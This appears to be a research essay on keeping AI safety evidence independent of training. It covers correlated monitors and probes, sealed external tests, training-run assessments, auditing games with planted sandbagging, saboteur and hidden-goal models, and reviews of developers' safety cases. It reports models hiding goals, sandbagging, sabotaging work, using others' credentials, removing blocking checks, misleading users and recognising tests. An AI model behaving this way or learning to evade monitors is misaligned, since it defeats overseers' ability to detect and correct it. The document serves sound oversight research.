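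A safety team could easily mistake related checks for independent ones, since it may use one written account of good behaviour to produce training data, instruct the judges and design the final test. If the account leaves out some way of misleading users, each check can work as intended and still miss it.

### How training makes checks fail together

Two checks can share errors before anyone trains a model against either. Training can make those shared errors matter more, and can create shared errors where there were none.

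Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought and a probe that reads activations each miss 10 per cent of unsafe models. A developer trains against the monitor until it never raises an alarm. The monitor now misses every model that is still unsafe. The correlation between the checks is undefined, because the monitor's result never varies. The developer needs to know how many of the remaining unsafe models the probe catches.

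If those models resemble the ones the monitor missed before training, the table at the start of this section applies to them. The probe misses 10 per cent if the checks were independent and 55 per cent if their correlation was 0.5. A developer who merely discards every model that fails the monitor gets the same result. When the checks are correlated, the probe misses a larger share because the easy cases have gone, though it is as good as before at assessing any given model.

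Training against the monitor can also produce kinds of unsafe models that didn't exist when researchers measured the correlation. The model might learn to leave incriminating words out of its reasoning but represent its plan internally as before, and the probe would still work. Or it might learn to carry out the plan in a way that changes both its reasoning and its activations. The probe could then miss nearly all the remaining cases, even if the two checks were independent at the start. Real checks differ in this way from Wong and Engels's simulated monitors, whose random errors gave the model no pattern to learn.

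A developer who measures a low correlation between the checks' failures before training learns that the checks missed different things in the models available then. The developer needs a different experiment to find out whether this will still be true after training.

### Training against one check and testing the others

A commenter on the forum LessWrong proposed such an experiment. Researchers would start with several methods of detecting misalignment and a benchmark for comparing them. They would train a model against one method and hold the others in reserve. They would then measure how much less often the model misbehaved, and how much worse the reserved methods had become at detecting the misbehaviour that remained.

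The researchers would need a way to identify misbehaviour without relying on any of the detectors, for instance by planting a known bad behaviour in the model. They would also need a comparison model that had the same training without the penalty, because ordinary training can change a model's reasoning and activations too. Repeating the experiment with each method as the training target would show which pairs of checks are safest to separate. Each method would need more than one run, because Zhou and Tao got opposite outcomes by changing only the random seed.

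The experiment could also fail if the penalty removed all the misbehaviour, because there would be none left to test the other methods on. Researchers might therefore have to choose conditions in which they expect some obfuscation, and the results might then apply less well to training runs where honesty is the easier option.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment with a set of misalignment detectors, but Mahmoud and colleagues ran a similar one with judges of answer quality. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of rubric items newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that all three held-out judges rejected. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and didn't trend upwards.

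As the model learned to exploit the weak judge, the held-out judges kept finding errors that the weak judge missed, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on some checks and reserve others. An outside medical benchmark also supported the held-out judges' findings. The model trained with the weak judge scored highest on this benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, although the weak judge's scores kept rising.

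But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't measure whether the held-out judges had become less accurate. They would not have counted an error that fooled all three, so their figures can't show how many of those there were. When they sorted the mistakes of the weak and strong training judges by type, they found nearly the same mix, even though the weak judge made about seven times as many. If the held-out judges also have some of these weaknesses, further training might exploit them.

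*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar test, in which one judge sets the reward and a stronger judge from another model family supplies the reference score. It acknowledges that the test alone can't rule out a reference judge "whose errors change with the policy" (the model being trained). Ruling that out would require human labels, or some other reliable measure, at several points in training.

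For moderately reliable checks, 20 models are enough to distinguish independent failures from failures with a correlation of 0.5. Suppose researchers have 20 independently trained models that still misbehave and that all evade the check used in training. A reserved check that misses 10 per cent of unsafe models would miss about two of these if its failures were independent of the training check's. It would miss about eleven if the correlation were 0.5 and training had only selected cases that the training check already missed.

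Much stronger claims are harder to support. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a reserved check misses fewer than one in 10,000 such models, researchers would need to test about 30,000 of them and find no misses. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion about software that must almost never fail. They argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

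## What independence from training would require

Experiments can rarely prove that two checks fail independently, so anyone who relies on a reserved check also needs to know how its evidence was produced. The failures described so far suggest six requirements.

| Requirement | What it prevents | How to verify it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results never enter the reward | The model learns to satisfy the check without behaving better | Sample what the graders and the reward function receive | The model can't learn from the check |
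| Results don't steer fixes, or someone counts each use and eventually retires the test | Repeated fixing hides a fault until the model passes | Let the evaluator keep the test and count the runs; review the log of fixes | Engineers lose a diagnostic tool, and someone must keep writing new tests |
| The developer can't see the test, and its content is absent from the training data | The developer or the model prepares for these particular questions | Search the training data; run the test where the developer can't record it | The developer can't help the evaluator or point out a bad question |
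| The judges descend from neither the tested model nor its reward model | A judge approves mistakes that it shares with the model | Keep records of the models that supplied each judge's weights, data and labels | The best available judge may be a relative |
| The evaluator doesn't answer to the team that ships the model | Commercial pressure softens or delays a bad result | Examine reporting lines, contracts and the right to publish | Outsiders know less about the model |
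| The evidence concerns the exact version that people use | The developer tests one model and releases another | Compare version identifiers | Every update needs some retesting |

The requirement on fixes is probably the hardest to meet, and counting how often the test is run is a compromise. An evaluator who keeps the test knows how many times the developer has asked to run it, but if the developer keeps it, outsiders have to rely on the developer's count.

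Records of which models a judge was derived from can also be incomplete. The Google and Writer models that shared nearly all their errors had no publicly known connection. An evaluator should therefore also measure how often a judge and the tested model make the same mistakes.

The six requirements only stop training and the developer's own work from making a good test worse. A test that meets all six can still be uninformative, because the model may recognise a contrived scenario that nobody has used before, or the test may measure the wrong thing.

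### Keeping the test secret from the developer

An evaluator who wants to hide a test has to run it on a model that the developer also wants to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. It exists when each side needs something that the other wants to hide:

owner's secrets ∩ evaluator's needs ≠ ∅, and evaluator's secrets ∩ owner's needs ≠ ∅

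The evaluator may need access to the model's activations or details of its training. The model's owner may need assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and protects what it sees. The obvious way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, but this reveals the test to the owner.

Evaluators usually reach a model through an interface that its developer runs, so the developer could record every question. Some developers offer certain customers a no-retention option, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether this covers outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify that a developer was honouring it. Because of the risk that questions would be recorded, the makers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept their fully private set away from the interface.

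A neutral intermediary could see both sides' information and tell each only what it needs to know, though developers would have to give up some control. Secure enclaves, which are areas of a chip that shield data from the machine's owner, could provide some of this privacy. An early demonstration could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on cryptographic proof that a developer isn't keeping a log.

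Using each test only once makes secrecy less important, because a developer who records the questions learns about a test that won't be used again. The record would still help with later tests in the same style, so the evaluator has to change more than the wording from one test to the next.

Keeping tests secret from developers can also make an audit less effective. After the evaluation group ARC (now METR) audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic read the report and realised that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators deeper access and let them rediscover what the developer already knows. They accept that outsiders need some assurance that a secret test is good, and suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators. Evaluators could also publish each test after retiring it.

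### Testing the version that people use

A developer may be tempted to submit one version for testing and release another, because the version most useful to customers may not do best in an audit. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works, so that evaluators and customers can confirm they have the same one. The identifier would have to cover the model's standing instructions, tools and sampling settings as well as its weights, since any of these can change what the model does.

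Model identifiers work because developers freeze a model's weights before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a coding assistant whose weights keep changing as users accept or reject its suggestions. Users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. After six months, the safety report no longer describes the model in use. Continuous testing would cause another problem, because the assistant could learn from the tests. An evaluator could avoid that by testing a copy and deleting it afterwards.

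The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post proposes limiting how far a model may drift before it needs a new test, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned in use. It does not present either measure as fully developed, and it expects frontier models that keep learning in use to be some way off. The debate-based plan of Buhl and colleagues would deliberately create the same difficulty, because it keeps retraining an agent while it works. A test of one version would then have to provide evidence about the process that produces all later versions.

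### What engineering standards mean by independence

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, requires a more independent assessor when a failure could cause more harm. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), written for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, adapts the standard's rules to computer-controlled mining equipment.

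| Harm that a failure could cause | Independent person | Independent department | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury that needs no emergency treatment | Highly recommended | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| Serious injury | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | No recommendation |
| Life-threatening injury | Not recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work being assessed, and an independent department is separate from the departments that do the work. A third party has separate management and resources but can belong to the same company. *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*, by the industrial controls maker Omron, cites a note in the standard that lets a company use its own specialists if they are separate enough from the developers.

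Sammarco and Fries also list features that can call for more independence, including complexity, novel technology and a lack of service history, all of which a new frontier model has.

Other industries follow the same principle. ISO 26262, for electronics in road vehicles, sets three increasing levels of independence. The check must be done by a different person, by someone outside the team, or by someone independent of the department responsible for releasing the product. DO-178C, for aircraft software, focuses more on individual tasks, and for the most critical software it requires someone other than the author to verify much of the work.

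These rules concern the relation between the assessor and the people who built the product. They were written for products that don't learn from their tests, though engineers do change a product after a bad assessment. Under the mining recommendations, an assessor who withholds acceptance lists the actions needed to gain it, and the manufacturer carries them out. This makes sense for mining equipment because the assessor can trace a hazard to a requirement, then to a part of the design and a test, and can therefore check whether a repair has removed the cause.

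Nobody can yet trace a language model's dishonesty in that way. If the developer responds to the assessor's list by adding training data, the model may pass next time either because it has become more honest or because it has learned what this assessor looks for. Both explanations remain possible even if the assessor works for another company in another country.

In Volkswagen's emissions fraud, the people running the test were independent, but the cars were designed around the test, which the US Environmental Protection Agency had set. As Bucknall and colleagues recount, the cars' software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect when a test was under way, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. Those signals matched the official procedure precisely. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but training could produce something similar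 in a model without anyone intending it.

An evaluator with only an ordinary user's access may be unable to tell whether this has happened. Apollo Research argues that such evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is present and affects their results. It wants them to have the raw chain of thought, the model's activations, permission to fine-tune the model, and any tool the developer uses internally to make a model less aware of tests. This access would let evaluators investigate what produced a good score, provided training hasn't also altered what those tools measure.

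The standards give more useful guidance on when to assess. According to Intertek (2026), a certification company, IEC 61508 calls for several functional safety assessments over a system's life, though people commonly mistake the assessment for a final audit. Sammarco and Fries recommend a preliminary assessment during development to examine the procedures and plans before anyone judges the product.

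### Assessing the training run

Apollo Research proposes that outside assessors also examine frontier models during training. These training-run assessments would cover post-training, the stages that turn a text-predicting model into a useful assistant.

In Apollo's argument, a scheming model must meet two conditions to go undetected in a test of the final version. It has to be competently covert, choosing well when to act and doing nothing egregious while its developers can oversee it. Its reasoning also has to be obfuscated, so that people can't read it well enough to predict what the model would have done in other circumstances. If either condition fails, Apollo thinks evaluators can find robust evidence of the model's goals. A model may take time to meet both conditions, so its goals may be easier to see at some point during training than at the end.

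Apollo considers this likely, but is very uncertain about it. The o3 checkpoints described earlier offer some support, because reasoning about oversight nearly vanished from the falsified-records test during alignment training. An assessor who had only the later checkpoint wouldn't have known there was a drop to explain. If a model's scheming is undetectable from the moment it appears, examining earlier checkpoints won't help.

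Checkpoint evaluations need the least access. The assessor tests intermediate checkpoints for power-seeking, long-term goals and a willingness to play along with training for the sake of those goals, without seeing any training data. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and send back the transcripts, or let the assessor question the checkpoints directly. Apollo prefers direct access because the assessor can follow up on surprises. It recommends that developers start right away with the fixed set, which is easier, but a developer who runs the tests also sees them, so they can't be kept secret from the developer.

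Data inspections go further than checkpoint evaluations. The assessor examines, in rising order of sensitivity, the example answers used for training, the reinforcement learning tasks and reward models, and the model's recorded attempts at those tasks. A checkpoint evaluation can show that a model plays along with training in the assessor's scenarios, but not whether it did so on its real training tasks, where training would have repeatedly rewarded it for scheming.

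The data may also reveal the cause. One broken dataset is fairly easy to fix, but a pressure spread over hundreds of tasks is not. Apollo worries that developers have an incentive to conclude that the cause is a single dataset.

Apollo suggests limiting what a developer reveals by starting with an old training run, or with only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The assessor could also send grading instructions for the developer to run on the data, and receive only the scores. But the assessor will almost certainly need to see some of the raw data to write good instructions.

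In a process review, the assessor reads the developer's log, perhaps with parts blacked out, of each decision to go back to a checkpoint, add a dataset or change a task, and the observation that prompted it. This exposes fewer secrets than a data inspection, and it is the only one of these assessments that directly covers the developer's own testing and fixing. A log can leave things out, so the assessor would want to compare it with the data. The developer would need to explain any dataset that was used in training but is missing from the log.

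Apollo gives several reasons for using outside assessors. Scheming that is hard to observe doesn't hurt the product, so rushed developers have little commercial reason to search for it. Even a developer who searched thoroughly couldn't publish the evidence, whereas an outsider could inspect it in confidence and report only the conclusion. One group of specialists could also serve several developers. Apollo intends to offer these assessments itself, which is a reason to read its case with some care, but the argument about credibility applies to any outside assessor.

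Assessors can avoid delay by working while training continues. But if they report a problem halfway through, the developer will want to fix it and ask them to test again, and their tests then become part of the training they were supposed to observe. They could interrupt only for something dangerous and hold back ordinary findings until the end, but the developer might then waste weeks training a model with a fault the assessors already know about.

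### Planting faults to test the auditors

However much access auditors have, someone needs to test how accurate they are. Researchers can deliberately train a fault into a model and see whether auditors find it. If the test also includes sound models, it estimates both rates in the likelihood ratio: how often auditors report a fault when there is one, and how often they report one when there isn't.

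In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to conceal its goal of exploiting its reward, then gave the model to four teams. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the goal. An automated auditor built by Anthropic researchers did much worse on the same model, succeeding only 13 per cent of the time, partly because it fixated on early hypotheses (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

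In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem. One team prepared five models. Two hid an ability during testing, which is called sandbagging, and three were sound but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. They had flagged all three sound models and missed one of the sandbaggers.

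With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors found the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. They had apparently flagged every model by then, in which case a flag had a likelihood ratio of 1. But the same training restored the sandbaggers' full performance, so developers may sometimes be able to remove sandbagging they can't reliably detect.

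Anthropic's test of its own pre-release audit went better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two that were not saboteurs. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. A researcher who reviews such results in real audits then had two hours to examine them, and he correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs.

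The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged damning transcripts from the other two, but these got lost among thousands of others. Treutlein and colleagues also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The audit therefore covers the kind of model that fails Apollo's first condition. Even if the audit catches all three saboteurs, the method could still, at 95 per cent confidence, miss up to 63 per cent of such models. Getting that limit below 10 per cent would take 29 saboteurs and no misses.

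Results also depend on how researchers train the fault into a model. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They taught the behaviours through sample conversations or through documents describing them, then trained the models not to confess. An auditing agent made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. Averaged over its tools, it succeeded 51 per cent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22 per cent on the hardest. A developer who tested auditors only on the easiest type would therefore measure more than twice the success rate of a developer who used only the hardest.

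The training against confession targeted one check, so its effect on other checks can be measured. Sheshadri and colleagues used a milder method, which only showed the models good answers, and a stronger one that also penalised confessions. Among models that had learned their behaviour from documents, tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's success rate by about 7 percentage points after the milder training but lowered it by 3.5 points after the stronger training. Neither method trained the models against those tools. Part of the effect may come from agents misusing noisy tools, but the result fits the worry that training against one check can weaken another.

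Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that the narrow training used to plant faults changes a small, readable part of a model. Planted faults could therefore be easier to find than faults that emerge gradually from ordinary training.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting faults in a model can cause other damage, which might make the faults harder to find. They took 80 published models, each trained to follow a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, and used DPO to teach the same rules to fresh copies of the base model. The published models had lost some general ability and their reasoning looked unnatural. The new versions were closer to the base model in both respects. Where general ability recovered most, the logit lens, a tool that reads predictions from a model's intermediate layers, also improved most at revealing the rule. This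 is a correlation for one tool out of nine, but it suggests that planted faults can make a method look worse as well as better, so a developer can't correct for them by lowering the success rate by a fixed amount.

A planted fault would resemble a natural one more closely if it went through the developer's whole process. Researchers could plant it early, apply the usual safety training and rounds of fixing, and then have auditors examine the model. This would show whether the process removes faults or hides them. It would also require something like an extra training run, so developers would probably use smaller models and have to argue that the result carries over to larger ones.

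### One release from start to finish

Suppose the developer of the office assistant in the earlier example is training a new version and wants evidence that the new assistant will admit its mistakes. The developer could divide its measures like this.

| Purpose | Measures | What happens to the results |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Tests of finished tasks; a judge that compares the assistant's actions with its reports to the user | They set the reward, and the developer never presents them as safety evidence |
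| Guiding fixes | 200 honesty scenarios; a monitor that reads the chain of thought; a probe for deception | Engineers read them freely, and log each use and each change that follows |
| Watching the run | Outside tests of several checkpoints; a review of the log | The assessor reports at the end, unless something dangerous turns up |
| Final evidence | Three sealed tests written and marked by an outside evaluator | The evaluator opens one at a time and uses each once |

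The judge used in training has access to actions as well as words, to address Levy's objection to monitors given only the reasoning. Engineers can use the chain of thought to find and repair a broken task, but they are not allowed to respond to bad reasoning by training on nicer reasoning. A busy team would find it hard to enforce this restriction on itself, so the assessor checks compliance using the log and the training data.

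The evaluator writes the sealed tests from its own description of honesty, using real office files where it can. It uses models from a different family as judges, and people mark a sample of the answers to check the judges' marking. Before receiving the assistant, the evaluator tries the tests on sound models and models with planted faults to estimate how often each kind passes. It then fixes the pass mark, and both sides agree in writing on what will happen if the assistant fails.

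If the assistant passes the first sealed test, the developer releases the version with that identifier. If it fails, that test is not used again. The evaluator gives every transcript to the engineers, who use them to make repairs, and then opens the second test.

The second test has to be new, as the made-up figures used earlier illustrate. Of 1,000 such assistants, 450 fail the first test, and all 450 are dishonest. Suppose the repairs make 135 of them honest, while 189 of the other 315 stay dishonest but learn to pass the first test.

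| Test after the repairs | Honest assistants that pass | Dishonest assistants that pass | Chance that a passing assistant is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old test again | 135 | 189 | 42% |
| A new test in much the same style, which 40% of dishonest ones pass | 135 | 126 | 52% |
| A new test that only 10% of dishonest ones pass | 135 | about 32 | 81% |

Once a new test is ready, there is little reason to protect the old one, and giving the developer its transcripts is better than reporting only that the assistant failed. If vaguer feedback meant that the repairs made just 45 assistants honest, an assistant that passed the best of these new tests would have a 53 per cent chance of being honest.

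The evaluator stops after three tests because an assistant that has failed repeatedly is more likely to have a fault that these engineers don't know how to repair. The fixed rates in the example ignore this. After a third failure, the developer goes back to a checkpoint from before the fault appeared or abandons the run. Whatever the outcome, the published report includes the number of failed tests. Later updates get a new identifier and, if they involve retraining, a new sealed test.

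### Secrecy, delay, expertise and waste

This arrangement requires developers to expose some of their most valuable information. Apollo Research separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data or chains of thought, from secrets that fit into a few sentences, such as a new training method. Assessors can examine bulk data on the developer's own machines, with a limit on how much data leaves them. A short secret is harder to contain because an assessor can't unlearn it. The usual protection is a confidentiality agreement, which financial auditors and chip factories that serve competing clients already work under. These agreements don't prevent every leak, so developers will probably accept process reviews well before they allow access to their reinforcement learning data.

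Delay is a smaller problem for assessments that run alongside training than for the sealed tests, which need a nearly finished model. The human part of Anthropic's successful audit took two hours, but the saboteurs in that audit weren't hiding. The auditors who faced sandbagging models spent 240 person-hours and did worse than guessing. Nobody knows how long a reliable audit of a well-hidden fault would take, so a developer can't yet be certain of finding one by waiting another week.

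Outsiders have limited expertise, and that won't change while they lack access. Developers hesitate to give sensitive access to people without a proven method, and those people can't develop a method without access. Apollo hopes to solve this problem through small pilot projects on old training runs. Outside groups could also demonstrate their skill by finding planted faults in models that contain no commercial secrets. For now, the best result on such a test is from an Anthropic employee who audited Anthropic's models with knowledge that few outsiders have. A separate department of the developer may be more competent to do part of the work, with outsiders checking what it does. IEC 61508 would accept such a department for some purposes.

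A developer that keeps a good detector out of training can't use it to improve the model, but rotating detectors reduces this loss. Once the evaluator has used a sealed test, the developer can use it to guide fixes and include it in the reward for the next model, so the benefit is delayed by only one generation. This works well for scenarios, which an evaluator can keep writing, but less well for a new kind of probe or monitor, since researchers may go years without finding another that works on different principles.

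If a developer has only one such detector, it could first run the experiment proposed on LessWrong by planting a fault in a small model and training that model against the detector. The developer would then have to trust that the results carry over to the full-sized model, whose faults are unknown. A developer who doesn't trust the results that far should keep the detector sealed.

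## How independent today's safety evidence is

Developers still do most of their safety testing themselves. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, from November 2026, describes in-house testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It mentions that this lets a developer find weaknesses during training and change its safety measures before release. Doing so also removes some of the test's value as evidence, and outsiders can only partly tell how much. OpenAI has published a good deal about its own practice since July 2026, when its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

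### Evidence before more training

After the breach, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it was using smaller training runs and evaluations to get more evidence of alignment before going ahead, and that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Companies have traditionally checked safety before a release, and checking earlier makes sense because a model can do damage before its release.

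But OpenAI also planned to use what it learned from evaluations in training. It was improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, and trying to reduce behaviour that exploits graders, tools or oversight. In the post, OpenAI doesn't commit to reserving any evaluations for the decision to proceed, or to reporting how many attempts came before a good result. The smaller runs could also miss faults that appear only at full scale.

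In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

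The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, one of which is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had accidentally broken this rule in the training that Redwood Research reviewed. Following the rule would not prevent spillover from graded answers, or stop engineers from adding training data in response to a worrying transcript.

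OpenAI also suggests tuning graders to penalise models that try to exploit their training environments. This may well reduce cheating, but it puts the developer's cheating detectors into the reward. A fall in the cheating they detect would be weak evidence, as it was with the Qwen Team's monitor. Another suggestion, having agents and people check the training data for faults, leaves the detectors out of the reward.

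Developers should also track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent of samples and a model remarks on being tested in 8 per cent. Engineers could make the tests more realistic or add training examples in which nobody mentions tests. Either change might bring the rate below 5 per cent, but only more realistic tests would give better evidence.

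The most useful guideline for outsiders may be the one to store transcripts so that nobody can alter them. OpenAI wants the transcripts for investigating incidents, but an assessor could also compare them with the developer's log of fixes. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use by employees or customers.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from sandboxed research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves open how often either body is involved. Under the mining recommendations, the Safety Advisory Group might count as an independent department if it is separate from the teams that build the models.

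### What OpenAI does with its results

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives the clearest account of what happens after a test. When OpenAI finds a fault in a model, it often builds a fixed set of tasks to measure that fault in later models. It also gives auditor agents large amounts of computing power to search for new faults. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. If an audit finds a fault that the fixed tasks miss, OpenAI builds a new test for it and uses that test to compare models and try out mitigations.

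This is a good way to find and repair faults, but it turns each discovery into a test that engineers work against. The auditor agents provide more independent evidence than the fixed tests, as long as the agents keep finding new ways to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI plans to make their work a core source of evidence for its safety cases. It would help if those cases reported what the agents found in the final model separately from the earlier findings that engineers had tried to fix.

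During reinforcement learning, OpenAI also tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour. In the system it described in August, classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimated that the system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation used by the activity it monitors.

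Developers use the flags to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Abandoning a run because of a flag is a way of using the monitor to choose between models, as MacDermott recommended, while modifying the run until the flags stop is the meta-optimisation that worries Apollo Research. A developer often has good reason to modify a run, particularly if the model is trying to break out of its sandbox. But the number of flags at the end is weak evidence of safety unless the developer also reports what it changed in response to earlier ones.

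OpenAI has used its tests to stop a release. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release but hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model.

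Returning to the base model discards much more than a late patch would, so it is fairly close to MacDermott's procedure, except that the engineers now know which faults to work on. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 system cards describe tests for misleading users and exceeding permissions, which are close to the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1. Better scores on those tests would be weaker evidence if engineers used the earlier failures to design the later training.

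OpenAI has some evidence from outside its artificial tests, from comparing how often models respected warnings in tests and in real use. Models that reasoned a lot about how they were being judged respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised OpenAI. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. As with the old ImageNet test, the ranking of models was more reliable than the absolute figures.

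Evidence from real use also has gaps. Monitors can miss misbehaviour, and OpenAI's researchers don't use models the way its customers do. The company also replays real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has different models continue from the same point. Another model simulates the responses of any tools, and mistakes in the simulation can reveal to the model being tested that the task isn't real.

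### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

A final test can easily become a target, as Petri did in Anthropic's work with automated researchers. It is unclear which of the tests of Anthropic's latest released models influenced training. Outsiders have examined some of the company's evidence. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in 2025 and its later one on Claude Opus 4.6.

According to Business Standard, Anthropic also argued in a November paper that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Longer tests would address this, but a developer who trained against them could lose that benefit.

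Google DeepMind combines automated safety tests with attempts by specialist teams to get past a model's safeguards. It is unclear whether the results influence training. But DeepMind has published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, including the tests, so outsiders can examine its reasoning in unusual detail. Because the tests are public, however, they may end up in later models' training data.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

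DeepMind's case is about inability. It claims that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, because that would require two abilities:

severe harm requires top human-level stealth AND situational awareness

the model lacks top human-level stealth OR situational awareness

An argument that a model is unable to scheme avoids some of the problems with safety evidence produced by training, since a developer is unlikely to train a model to fail tests of ability. But the developer does have reasons to improve the abilities being tested. One of these is situational awareness, which means that a model knows facts about itself and its setting and can use them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, point out that situational awareness makes a product more useful, so ordinary development will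 tend to undermine the case. They wanted DeepMind to specify what behaviour would invalidate its case.

The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case, using the Assurance 2.0 method of Bloomfield and Rushby. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification at the start and comments on a draft. To counter the bias of people who write their own safety cases, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, so their report is a strong source of objections but not a balanced estimate of the risk.

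They doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got past ordinary controls without anyone hiding it. An AI system with permission to make such changes might cause similar harm.

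The tests were also less varied than they looked. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would realise it had to modify a configuration file to complete its task. Barrett and colleagues counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. In another of the five, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time, which counts against relying on human oversight.

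The reviewers used likelihood-ratio reasoning to weigh the results. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model can't reliably do these particular tasks, and weak evidence that it lacks the abilities in real use. They gave no numbers because the tests overlapped and any probabilities would have been highly subjective.

The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. This weakens the "OR" in DeepMind's argument, because a model aware enough to fail one set of tests on purpose could fail the other set too. The two inabilities may therefore not be independent reasons for confidence.

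Systems that could cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Even with perfect tests of behaviour, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure, by the same calculation that gave 30,000 trials for one in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues conclude, as Butler and Finelli did before them, that testing from the outside can't provide this level of assurance.

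The broadest objection to relying on product tests is that they can't justify deployment without assurance about the process that made the product and the organisation responsible for it. This additional evidence is expected in aviation, car manufacturing, nuclear power and medical devices. Only this evidence can show how many earlier versions failed a test and what engineers changed between versions.

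The reviewers held DeepMind's case to the standard for a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or had written it as research. Some documents they found missing may exist inside the company. The reviewers also say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field, and they praise DeepMind for publishing enough to make a review possible.

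### What safety engineers would add

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a similar criticism of AI safety cases in general. Safety engineers begin a safety case early in development and maintain it until the system goes out of use. Writers on AI have mostly treated it as an argument for deployment that developers assemble after building the model. The argument is then that the model is safe because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it.

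Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test engines against bird strikes, but they consider an engine safe mainly because of their design decisions. A safety case that leaves out those decisions risks becoming what the field calls "paper safety", a document that justifies what the developer had already decided to do.

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, has argued that safety cases make people reason worse, so developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case would involve collecting evidence throughout development. They also disagree with researchers who think arguments about an organisation's culture are useful mainly for less capable systems. An opaque and highly capable model may depend even more on a careful organisation.

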